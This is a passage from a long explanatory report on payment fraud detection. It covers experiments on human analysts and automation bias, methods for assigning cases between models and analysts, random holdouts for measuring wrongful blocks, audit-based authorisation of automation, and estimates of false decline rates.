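|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in this condition | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Legitimate orders refused | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
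| Average time per order | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Orders escalated | Not possible | Not possible | 5.9% | 2.2% |

The analysts missed at least half of the fraud in every condition. In 2022, 69% of the orders they refused without the score were legitimate, as were 58% of those they refused with it. These orders were difficult because the software had already dealt with the easy ones, but the figures are still a reason not to treat an analyst's verdict as the truth.

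#### Were the analysts worth having?

With a fraud rate of 15%, approving every order would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were, but it would have let all the fraud through. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the order's value.

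On this measure, the analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, approving everything would have lost about 13%, and refusing everything 20%. So the analysts did better than either policy, before counting their wages.

Neither experiment tested letting the model decide these orders alone, using a single threshold between 500 and 617. A retailer would need that comparison to know whether its analysts improve on the model.

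#### Did the score help?

The score seemed to make the analysts worse in 2021 but better in 2022. In 2021, their accuracy fell to 51%, no better than random guessing, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

The different fraud rates do not fully explain this. If 15% of orders were fraudulent, the 2021 error rates would give an accuracy of about 77% without the score, the same as in 2022, but only 72% with it. After this adjustment, the experiments show similar accuracy for analysts working without the score, but different effects when the score is added.

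Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix of orders may have misled the analysts, who were used to much less fraud. Their own result deserves more weight because the samples were larger and the conditions closer to normal work. But the analysts always worked without the score first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. There were also only three analysts, which is too few to represent the profession.

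The 2022 average times appear to include ten minutes that the researchers assumed for each escalation. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer orders, and the analysts' own reading time hardly changed. With the score, analysts escalated less than half as often. Whether this is a real saving depends on whether the orders they no longer escalated needed that step, in which someone might phone the customer.

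#### How often analysts disagree

Jesus and colleagues also gave all three analysts the same small set of orders. Any two analysts agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% of the time with it. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.41 to −0.02.

The shared set was so small that a few orders could have caused the drop, and agreement rose to 85% with one type of explanation. But even at 77% agreement, two analysts would disagree on almost one order in four, so the outcome for a customer in the review band depends partly on which analyst opens the case.

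### Explanations of the score

The experiments tested three methods of explaining a fraud score: TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME. Each listed the six features that affected the score most, showing those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

In 2021, analysts were right 57% to 60% of the time with explanations and 51% with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2022, explanations made no clear difference to accuracy or cost, and the average time rose from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67.

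Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried fake explanations. Some listed random features, while others listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the internet address. The analysts did about as well with these as with the real ones. But the real explanations made them more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They trusted the fake explanations less, but didn't escalate more orders when they saw them. Analysts could therefore tell their firm they like a new explanation tool even if it doesn't help.

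In interviews, the analysts said the explanations directed their attention to parts of an order, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to the company's past decisions. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the relevant information so they wouldn't have to scan the whole order.

Language models can write fuller explanations, but Gabani found that evaluations of AI-written case files mostly leave out tests with people. Such tests would need to check whether the files help analysts and whether they make analysts too trusting. In other fields, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An analyst can check "this delivery address appears in four earlier chargebacks" in seconds if the file links to the four cases,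 but "this purchase does not fit the customer's profile" is much harder to check.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. An analyst with this bias might reject a legitimate order because its fraud score is high, or miss an obvious fraud because the system didn't flag it.

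The Feedzai experiments can't show how often this happens, because the analysts judged different orders with and without the score. To measure it directly, researchers have to record what a person thinks before and after seeing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with medical experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. A value of 25% separated two results.

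In 560 assessments, the experts changed their judgement to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments), so counting only the switches, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

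The design of the review task also affects whether people correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A fraud team could discourage corrections by letting analysts accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

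Experts doing their real work may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four of those tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies of this kind did find the bias, it was much weaker. Several of the other studies used online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and have no stake in the answers.

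That offers limited reassurance about fraud analysts. At 51 seconds an order, an analyst would review more than 500 orders in an eight-hour day. Someone with a daily target that high has much the same reason to hurry as an online worker.

### Learning to defer

A review band sends people the cases where the model's score is inconclusive, but some of those cases are just as hard for people. A method called learning to defer trains software to estimate whether the model or a person is more likely to judge each case correctly, and to assign the case accordingly.

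Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about the camera order and the same chance for an order for a download code sent to a new email address. Analysts get 90% of orders like the camera order right, because they can phone the hotel, but only 60% of orders like the download code. A review band would send both orders to an analyst, while learning to defer would send only the camera order and let the model decide the other.

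In a team with several analysts, the software estimates this for each of them. Let *x* be everything known about a case and *j* stand for any one analyst. The model keeps the case if

$$P(\text{model is right}\mid x) > P(\text{analyst } j \text{ is right}\mid x)\quad\text{for every } j$$

Otherwise the case goes to the analyst most likely to be right. This version treats all mistakes as equally costly and assumes that analysts have unlimited time, which is unrealistic for a fraud team.

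#### DeCCaF: costs and workloads

DeCCaF, the assignment method that Alves and colleagues developed at Feedzai, addresses both problems. Its training weights each mistake by its cost. The software then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, while keeping each analyst's caseload within its limit.

The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. Many earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case, which no firm would normally pay for.

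Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, not on payments. The nine analysts were also simulated. A program generated their decisions by taking the correct answer for each application and reversing it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the model's score.

The test covered six scenarios with different costs and numbers of alerts. In one of them, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection. The costs per 100 alerts, measured in missed frauds, were:

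| How the alerts were decided | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 |
| Let the model decide alone | 4.58 |
| Divide cases at random between the model and nine simulated analysts | 4.0 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which combined the lowest cost for wrongful rejections with the smaller number of alerts, it did not clearly beat the earlier method or random assignment, and its estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than guessing.

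The researchers also designed the simulated analysts so that each would do better, on average, than rejecting every alert. The test is therefore a fair comparison of ways to divide the work, but it can't show that real analysts would improve on a model.

#### FiFAR: 50 simulated analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a larger dataset for testing such methods, again built on artificial account applications. It contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, some look at only a few features, and some are especially likely to reject older applicants.

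Each method received one penalty point for every missed fraud and about a twentieth of a point for every wrongful rejection. The model alone received 918 points. A simple review band, which rejected the 5% of cases the model scored highest and assigned the next-highest to analysts at random, received about 750. Two other, more elaborate methods, which predicted each analyst's mistakes, received between 765 and 790.

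Modelling each analyst individually therefore made results worse with this mixed team, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to learn each person's weaknesses. One of the elaborate methods did beat random assignment with teams whose behaviour was easier to predict.

The results for simulated analysts who follow the model's score are especially relevant to automation bias. Individually, they were about as accurate as the standard analysts. But with random assignment, a team of them reduced the loss only to about 815, compared with about 740 for the standard team. Their reduction was more than 40% smaller, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes as the model.

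The FiFAR paper emphasises that simulated analysts can't replace real ones, and that a firm would have to collect its own analysts' decisions before using such a system. If the software sends the hardest cases to the best analysts, their error rates will rise and they may look worse than their colleagues. The DeCCaF paper suggests periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make comparisons fairer and help the system track changes in analysts' performance.

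### Reviewing against the clock

An analyst can only help if they reach the case before the hold ends and the transfer goes through. In PixSim, their simulation of Brazil's instant payments, Zeimarani and colleagues set the number of alerts so that reviewing them all would keep five analysts busy. Under the fixed rule, which ignores the length of the queue, the share of alerts that ran out of time was:

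| Analysts | Alerts that ran out of time |
|---|---|
| Six | 2% |
| Five | 19% |
| Four | 59% |
| Three | 77% |

Losing one analyst out of six increased the number of unreviewed alerts about ninefold. A team of five has just enough time for the average workload, so it has no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

The simulated reviews take a median of six minutes. A few take much longer, which raises the average to about seven, so each analyst can finish roughly four cases within a half-hour hold. If three analysts are on duty and more than a dozen alerts are already waiting, a new alert will probably expire before anyone opens it.

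Analysts can still make the wrong decision once they reach a case. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts refuse 55% of the social-engineering fraud they review (where a criminal deceives the payer) and 85% of account takeovers. They also assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. Neither these figures nor the six-minute median comes from measurements of real analysts. The gap between 55% and 85% is plausible, because scams leave fewer traces than account takeovers.

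PixSim's assumption that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments looks too low. In Feedzai's 2022 experiment, analysts who saw the score refused 12% of legitimate orders. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are scams. Under PixSim's assumptions, its analysts would stop 55 scams and wrongly refuse 27 legitimate payments. With the error rates from the experiment, they would stop 49 scams and wrongly refuse 108 legitimate payments. Card orders and instant transfers are different enough that neither estimate is reliable, so a bank would have to measure its own analysts' error rates.

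Even at 3%, the simulated analysts caused most of the harm to honest customers, so sending a payment to a person is not necessarily gentler than blocking it automatically. With a full team, the analysts made 361 of the 404 wrongful refusals, and the automatic block made the other 43.

### When review is more than a formality

Analysts need enough time to read each case, even at the busiest hour. A manager can check this by comparing how long analysts spend on cases where they accept the system's recommendation with how long they spend on the rest. If they typically accept a recommendation to refuse a $2,000 order within five seconds, they are probably not reading the order.

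Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the model. Contact with the customer is the most useful source. Hiding the score at first can also help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. But this takes time, and analysts in Feedzai's 2022 experiment refused more legitimate orders when they had no score at all. A reasonable compromise is to hide the score only until the reviewer has made a first judgement, and to do this for a sample of ordinary payments and every proposed account freeze.

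A case file written by an AI agent is not independent evidence, even if it is full of facts. In tests of the *FAA Framework*, 72% to 83% of the steps in an investigation supported the final decision. Either a sound investigation or a one-sided one could produce that result. The analyst should be able to open the original records and look for what the agent left out.

Analysts must be free to disagree with an automatic block. If they can confirm a block alone but need a manager's approval to lift it, most doubtful blocks will stand. Pay and targets can also discourage analysts from lifting blocks. An analyst may learn of an approved fraud months later, when the chargeback arrives, but will usually never find out that a refused customer was honest. Escalating a difficult case takes time, so a firm that wants analysts to do it shouldn't count that time against their speed.

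Finally, the firm needs to record each analyst's first judgement, the system's recommendation and the final decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that establishing automation bias usually takes several data points, not a single decision. The rate at which an analyst overrules the system is also not enough by itself, because a rate of 1% could mean that the system is excellent or that the analyst has stopped paying attention.

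A firm can test whether an analyst catches wrong recommendations by attaching some to old cases whose outcome it knows, mixing these in with new cases, and counting how often the analyst corrects them. The test needs many such cases. An analyst who corrects half of these mistakes in the long run could easily correct anywhere from 6 to 14 in a batch of 20, or 30% to 70%. With 100 cases, the usual range narrows to 40% to 60%.

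## Measuring whether blocks were right

A firm can test its analysts on old cases only if it knows how those cases turned out, and for blocked payments it usually doesn't. Suppose someone tries to buy a $240 coat online on 3 March and the shop's software refuses the payment. If the software had approved it, the cardholder would probably have disputed the payment by the end of May if the buyer was a thief, but not if the buyer was the cardholder. Because the payment never went through, there is nothing to dispute, and in June the shop's records look the same whether it stopped a thief or turned away a real customer.

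*SR-Fraud* points out that this gap in knowledge, known as selective labels, hides wrongful blocks but not missed fraud. Zamir writes in *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, a guide from the fraud-prevention vendor Sardine, that fraud managers can give an exact count of last month's chargebacks but not of the good customers they blocked.

A firm can learn whether an approved payment was fraudulent, but label delay means it has to wait. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud models, Manapat leaves the latest 60 days out of the training data so that disputes have time to arrive. Zamir recommends waiting at least 30 days and preferably 90. A firm that relaxes its threshold and checks the results after a week will probably think the change was safe, because most victims won't have noticed the fraud yet. The Ritz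 Herald notes that some disputes turn out to be billing errors or disagreements with the shop, so even a late label can be wrong.

### How a system confirms its own mistakes

Suppose a shop's model blocks 100 orders sent to parcel lockers, of which only 20 are fraudulent. If the shop records all 100 as fraud and retrains the model, the new version learns to treat such orders as always fraudulent. It then blocks similar orders that the old version would have approved. The shop records those as fraud too, so its records count every block as correct, even when the order was legitimate.

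Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, tested this at Feedzai on more than 500,000 real applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained models over four rounds, moving forward a month each time. When training each new model, they treated any flag from an earlier model as confirmation of fraud, which they describe as common practice. They set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of the applicants labelled legitimate under this practice.

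The true rate was much higher and kept rising. Among older applicants, it rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, while the bank would still have believed it was 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not solve the problem, because the thresholds relied on the same false labels. Dropping the oldest training data brought the believed and true rates closer together but seemed to widen the difference between age groups.

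Leaving blocked payments out of the training data avoids the false labels but also removes examples of fraud that a new model needs. Manapat describes retraining a model a year after launch, with the same features and algorithm, and getting much worse results. He says this was mainly because the first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the second had few examples of it to learn from, although fraudsters had also changed their behaviour. Blocked payments can make up much of the data. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBay training set with 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones.

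### Releasing a random share of blocked payments

The most direct remedy is a random holdout, in which the firm lets through a small, randomly chosen share of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see what happens. Manapat explains Stripe's version with invented figures for a million payments, where the system blocks scores above 50 but releases 5% of them:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
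|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 above the threshold, so the 4,000 frauds among the released payments imply about 80,000 among all 100,000 payments above the threshold. The other 20,000 were legitimate, so the blocking rule's precision is about 80%. Adding the 10,000 frauds that the rule missed brings the total to about 90,000, so its recall is about 89%. Without the holdout, Stripe would have known about only the 10,000 missed frauds.

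The drawback is that Stripe would knowingly have let 4,000 frauds through. At £132 each, the average loss on remote card fraud in Britain, that would cost about £528,000. To reduce the cost, Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and as few as one in 10,000 of those that score 100. Each payment then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of release, *q*:

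$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{\text{sum of } 1/q \text{ over released payments that were fraudulent}}{\text{sum of } 1/q \text{ over all released payments}}$$

The estimates can be unstable because a payment released with odds of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring. Retries are also a problem, because ten attempts by one thief are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice for the whole checkout session, so that either every attempt goes through or none does.

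Once a firm has this data, it can test any number of other models and thresholds on it. It can also give the released payments the same weights when it trains the next model, which restores the missing examples of obvious fraud.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a related approach that favours releasing payments where the expected loss is small or the model's prediction is uncertain. This costs less than uniform random release, but a firm that never releases payments its model confidently predicts are fraudulent will never discover which of those predictions are wrong. Insurers face a similar choice when deciding which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that there is always a trade-off between catching known types of fraud and learning about new ones.

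#### Holdouts in use

The payment processor Adyen runs a random holdout for the shops that use it. According to Adyen's *Control traffic*, a very small percentage of payments go through regardless of their risk result, and shops can see which ones. An earlier version of that page called this "an industry standard practice". Adyen excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments that have been refused several times in a row, and anything on a shop's block or trust lists. These exclusions limit losses, but a shop can't use the holdout to learn whether it is right to block large purchases or customers who keep trying after being refused.

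A holdout also needs a lot of traffic. Zamir says firms typically exempt 1% of all their traffic from fraud checks. At that rate, a shop that would otherwise block 100 payments a month learns the outcome of about one of them.

At Booking.com, the random sample was more useful for training than a far larger amount of ordinary data. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a conventional tree model trained on the sample alone reached an average precision of 0.471. Adding 10 to 100 times as many records from outside the sample lowered this to 0.441, because the fraud system had influenced which of those records had labels. A standard statistical correction barely helped. A neural network pretrained on all the records and then trained further on the random sample did best, at 0.491. It needed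 only 60–70% of the sample to match the tree model, so a firm using such a network could run a smaller holdout.

Holdouts are harder to justify for bank transfers. If a bank suspects that a customer is about to send their savings to a criminal, it can't reasonably let the payment go through to get better data. It can hold the payment and investigate instead.

### Checking blocks without releasing them

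The other remedies are safer, but each one gives a more distorted picture:

| Method | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random release | Fraud on the released payments | Little, apart from the payments that the firm excludes |
| Expert audit of blocked cases | Skilled analysts' time | Analysts may repeat the model's mistakes |
| Asking the customer | Messages and calls | Many people don't answer, and fraudsters lie |
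| Watching for successful retries | Software to link a customer's attempts | Misses customers who give up |
| Estimating outcomes from scores | Very little | Assumes that the scores are right |

In an expert audit, experienced investigators examine a sample of past blocks and judge which were wrong. Nobody is waiting for the answer, so they can spend longer on each case than in live review. Zamir says some cases will remain unclear, but that this matters less than in live review because the aim is to find the worst rules, not an exact error rate. The verdicts can also be wrong. In Feedzai's experiments, more than half the orders that professional analysts refused were legitimate. If auditors make the same mistakes as the model, the audit will make the blocks look more accurate than they are.

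Asking customers adds information, but the people who answer are not a random sample. Suppose a bank asks 100 customers whether a blocked payment was theirs, and 30 reply, 24 of them with "yes". Even if nobody lied, the number of legitimate payments could be anywhere from 24 to 94. Zamir advises asking only customers the firm already knows who have logged in securely. A "yes" should not lift the block automatically, because thieves could then unblock their own payments.

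Zamir considers successful retries the most underrated evidence. If the coat buyer pays with another card from the same device ten minutes later and nobody disputes the payment, the first refusal was probably a mistake. The firm has to wait to see whether the payment is disputed, because thieves retry too. The fraudster whom Han and colleagues traced at Ant International succeeded on the third attempt. The firm also has to link attempts by the same person, not just the same account. If a thief takes over an account and the real owner shops the next day, the owner's purchase doesn't show that blocking the thief was wrong. Customers who buy the coat from a competitor instead never appear in the data.

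#### Estimating the missing outcomes

Some firms use their models to fill in the missing outcomes of blocked payments, a technique that lenders call reject inference. At eBay, Qu and colleagues trained a system on both approved and blocked payments, rewarding it on the blocked ones for agreeing with the company's newest fraud score. When set to catch 80% of fraud by value, the system had a precision of 55%, compared with 50% for one trained only on approved payments.

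That is a useful gain, but the test relied on chargebacks, which only approved payments can produce, so it can't show whether the system was right about blocked payments. Qu and colleagues warn that the method can carry over the old system's bias if the new scores lack information that led to the original blocks. They also warn against treating its estimates as true outcomes.

*SR-Fraud* uses a different stand-in, the outcomes of similar payments that were allowed. Its language-model agent rates payments from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. To choose which payments rated 4 to release, the system uses the outcomes of similar payments rated 3. The test used past payments with known outcomes, so the researchers could check this shortcut. With the true outcomes, the system would have released the same general type of payment, but slightly fewer of them, and its recall would have been 2.7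 percentage points higher. The shortcut worked fairly well just above the threshold, but it provides little information about payments with much higher scores, which have no close equivalents among the approved ones.

### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, August 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a firm has enough evidence to let software act alone. Deng argues that the firm should automate an action only if recent randomised audits show that the action's error rate is below a set limit, even if the fraud score ranks payments well.

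The firm first chooses its limits. One is the largest acceptable share of fraud among automatically approved payments, and the other is the largest acceptable share of legitimate payments among automatic blocks. It also lists the thresholds it might use and decides how quickly it thinks the error rates could change. Then it repeats these steps every day, or at some other fixed interval:

1. Check a random sample of all payments, including those the software would handle alone.
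2. For each possible threshold, use the audits whose results have arrived to calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
3. Add an allowance for the age of those audits.
4. Automate the action if the total is within the limit, using the threshold that covers the most payments.
5. Send everything else to people.

If the ranges for approving and blocking overlap, the firm keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic blocking. Deng calls the method freshness-constrained audit capacity.

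#### Why past audits cannot settle the matter

No amount of past data can guarantee that today's automatic decisions are safe. Two firms could have identical records up to this morning. Every payment the software approves today might be legitimate at one firm but fraudulent at the other, because a criminal gang there has just learned how to get very low scores. The outcomes won't arrive for weeks, so any method based on the data will make the same decision at both firms and can't be safe at both.

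Deng's proof formalises this argument. A guarantee is possible only with an assumption about how much the error rate can have changed since the audits. In Deng's framework, the assumption is

$$\text{error rate today} \le \text{average error rate in the audits} + L \times \text{average age of the audits}$$

where *L* is the most the rate could rise per day. Watching for changes in the scores is not enough to determine *L*, because the gang's payments may have the same scores as everyone else's.

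#### How many audits a firm needs

The calculation is simplest when the auditors find no errors. If the true error rate is *α*, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the firm needs that chance to be at most *δ* = 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A limit of 5% requires 59 clean audits, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. These figures apply to a single test of one threshold. A firm that tries many thresholds every day will eventually find one that passes by luck, so Deng divides the 5% chance of error among all the tests. With 40 possible thresholds for each action, the requirements become:

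| Error limit | One test | First check with 40 thresholds per action | Hundredth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 154 | 334 |
| 2% | 149 | 390 | 846 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,872 | 17,078 |

Using older audits raises the required number further. Suppose the limit is 5%, the audits are 20 days old on average, and the firm assumes that the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a day. The error rate could then have risen by 2 points since the audits, which lowers the effective limit to 3%, so a single test needs 99 clean audits instead of 59. If the audits are 50 days old, the possible rise equals the whole limit and no number of audits is enough.

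A 5% limit on wrongful blocks is demanding because it requires at least 95% of blocked payments to be fraudulent. In Manapat's example, 20% of the payments above the threshold were legitimate, so his blocking rule would exceed the limit no matter how many of them the firm audited.

#### A decision record

Deng's framework produces a record of each decision. One example comes from the first test day of IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments:

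| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Approve payments with a score of 0.0373 or less |
| Evidence | 6,643 audits, 85 of them fraudulent, with an average age of 15.2 days |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 1.906% |
| Allowance for change | 0% |
| Limit | 2% |
| Decision | Automatic approval authorised, automatic blocking unavailable |

Auditors found an error rate of 1.28%. The upper bound is higher because it allows for chance and for the number of thresholds tested, but it is still just within the limit. The software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to people. Auditors also checked 308 of the approved payments, so people reviewed 798 payments in total, or 24.4%. Of the approved payments, 41, or 1.48%, later turned out to be fraudulent.

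The margin was thin. If the firm had assumed the error rate could rise by even 0.007 percentage points a day, the 15-day-old evidence would have failed the test at this threshold. A lower threshold, which would approve fewer payments, might still have passed.

#### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the method on three public datasets, with a different audit rate for each and a stricter error limit for the ULB-Worldline data:

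| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approvals | Share audited | Automated | Needing human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline, European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++, blockchain transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated payments. The average share of fraud among approved payments stayed below the limit on all three datasets, but a system can keep this share low and still miss much of the fraud. On IEEE-CIS, where 3.7% of the test payments were fraudulent, these figures imply that the software automatically approved roughly a third of all the fraud.

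The certificate also counts the number of payments rather than their value. In the ULB data, fraud's share of the approved value was about three times its share of the approved payments.

Almost all the automated decisions were approvals. Deng's method authorised automatic blocking only on the blockchain data, where fraud was more common and auditors checked the largest share of cases. The ULB data contained too little fraud for blocking to be authorised. Its development and test periods had 346 frauds in total, so a 20% audit would find about 69, but even the first authorisation needed 154 clean audits. IEEE-CIS contained much more fraud, so the more likely obstacle there is that too many legitimate payments had high scores.

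More auditing does not always reduce human workload. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut the workload from 27.0% to 23.2% of payments, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At a 30% audit rate, the workload rose to 37.6%, because the audits took more time than the automation saved.

Automation also depends on the model, and fell to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4% on the three datasets when Deng replaced the tree model with a simpler one.

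#### How much depends on the assumption about change

All these headline results assume that the error rate doesn't change after the audits. On IEEE-CIS, allowing for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day cuts automation from 84.4% to 53.0%. Allowing for 0.05 points a day cuts it to 5.4%, and allowing for 0.1 points cuts it to zero.

A firm that sets the allowance for change too low loses the protection. In one set of simulations, the error rate had risen above the limit since the audits. When the firm made no allowance for this, the method authorised unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct allowance, this fell to 4% or less. An allowance 50% too large was safer still, but the method then authorised only 1.2% of the automation that was safe, compared with 29.5% under the correct allowance. Deng also tried to estimate the allowance from past audits, but there were too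 few to give a useful figure, so in practice somebody at the firm has to choose it.

A simpler policy, which set the thresholds once using earlier audits, did about as well on these datasets. It automated 81.9%, 88.6% and 86.6% of cases, also with average errors below the limits. Since Deng's method did not save more work, the case for it is that it can withdraw automation when the evidence gets worse or too old.

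Deng also ran a stress test on BAF, a synthetic set of bank account applications, and decided in advance that automation should stop completely when the allowance reached 10% of the error limit per month. The test failed in all ten runs, and the method still automated 99.2% of cases. The evidence was only about a month old, so the allowance used just 0.2 points of the 2% limit. Only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent, so the software could approve almost everyone and stay within the limit. The failure is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, but it shows that a firm can meet an error limit so loose that it provides hardly any protection.

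#### From simulated audits to real ones

Deng's tests simulated audits without analysts, by randomly revealing some of the outcomes already recorded in public datasets after a short delay, which was three days for the main IEEE-CIS results. The simulated audits were therefore never wrong, whereas the analysts in Feedzai's experiments missed at least half of the fraud. Real chargebacks also take much longer than three days. If the audits were 60 days old on average, an allowance of 0.02 points a day would use up 1.2 points of a 2% limit.

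The tests also count reviews but don't model the queue. On the ULB data, people had to review about 35% of payments in a typical hour, but every payment in the worst 5% of hours. As in the PixSim simulation, a team with only enough staff for the average workload would fall behind.

For approved payments, a firm could replace many of the audits with ordinary chargebacks if it is willing to wait for them. Automatic blocks have no comparable source of evidence. A shop that releases 5% of its blocked payments at random would have to block about 3,080 payments to get the 154 outcomes needed for a 5% limit, and all 154 released payments would have to turn out to be fraudulent.

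## Errors on legitimate customers

Few firms run the random holdouts that would show how often they decline honest customers. Mattei and Inhofe (2024), in *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, interviewed senior staff at 200 large and mid-sized online merchants in the US and UK. About 70% of the merchants tracked false declines. Of those, only 16% in the US and 24% in the UK measured them mainly by approving some suspicious orders and waiting for chargebacks. More of them counted customers who succeeded on a second attempt or who complained. Most published error rates are therefore estimates, and people often compare rates that measure different things.

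### One shop, three error rates

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders a month, 100 of them fraudulent. It refuses 200 orders, 80 fraudulent and 120 legitimate. Those 120 wrongly refused orders are 1.2% of all orders but 60% of refusals. If each honest customer orders once a month and the errors fall at random, about 14% of honest customers will have at least one order wrongly refused in a year.

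All three rates resemble published figures. The research firm Aite-Novarica Group surveyed US merchants in 2022 and published the results in *Greater collaboration will be key as merchants seek to balance fraud prevention*. An executive at a fraud-prevention vendor cites unnamed studies of automatic refusals in ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud*. Marchini and Van Dyke (2015), in *Overcoming False Positives*, asked 3,200 US consumers whether any of their payments had been declined.

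| Source | Reported rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Aite-Novarica Group | 1.16% | Online sales |
| Mattei and Inhofe | 1.51% | Online sales, by value |
| Visa, survey in late 2025 | 2% to 10%, according to 65% of merchants | "eCommerce orders", without saying which |
| ClearSale | At least 58% | Suspicious orders refused automatically |
| Marchini and Van Dyke | 15% | Cardholders, over a year |

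The newest of these figures is the hardest to interpret. Visa and its partners asked fraud staff to estimate their "rate of false positives" on online orders. Some may have divided by all orders, others by refused orders or by alerts. The same staff estimated that 3.5% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent, roughly 50 times the rate for remote card payments in the EU and EEA. The merchants come from more countries and may count refund abuse as fraud, but the gap is large enough to treat their other estimates with caution.

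Merchants also tend to underestimate their false decline rates. Only 12% of those Mattei and Inhofe interviewed estimated a rate of 3% or more, but when the researchers calculated the rates from data the merchants supplied, 44% were above 3%. With that many high rates, a simple average would exceed the published average of 1.51%, so the published figure probably gives more weight to the largest merchants, which tended to have lower rates.

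Visa's survey suggests that false positives may be rising, since more merchants than a year earlier estimated a rate between 2% and 5%, and fewer estimated a lower one. But the new survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, which could explain the change. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* defines the false positive rate as the share of legitimate payments that a firm wrongly declines. Stripe's *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)* (2026) reports that false positives among users of the company's fraud tool have halved in three years. It does not give the rate itself, so the fall could be from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

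A reasonable working estimate of false declines at large British and American merchants is 1% to 2% of online sales. There isn't even a rough estimate for wrongful freezes, and the best figures come from regulators' investigations of particular failures.

### Where the industry totals come from

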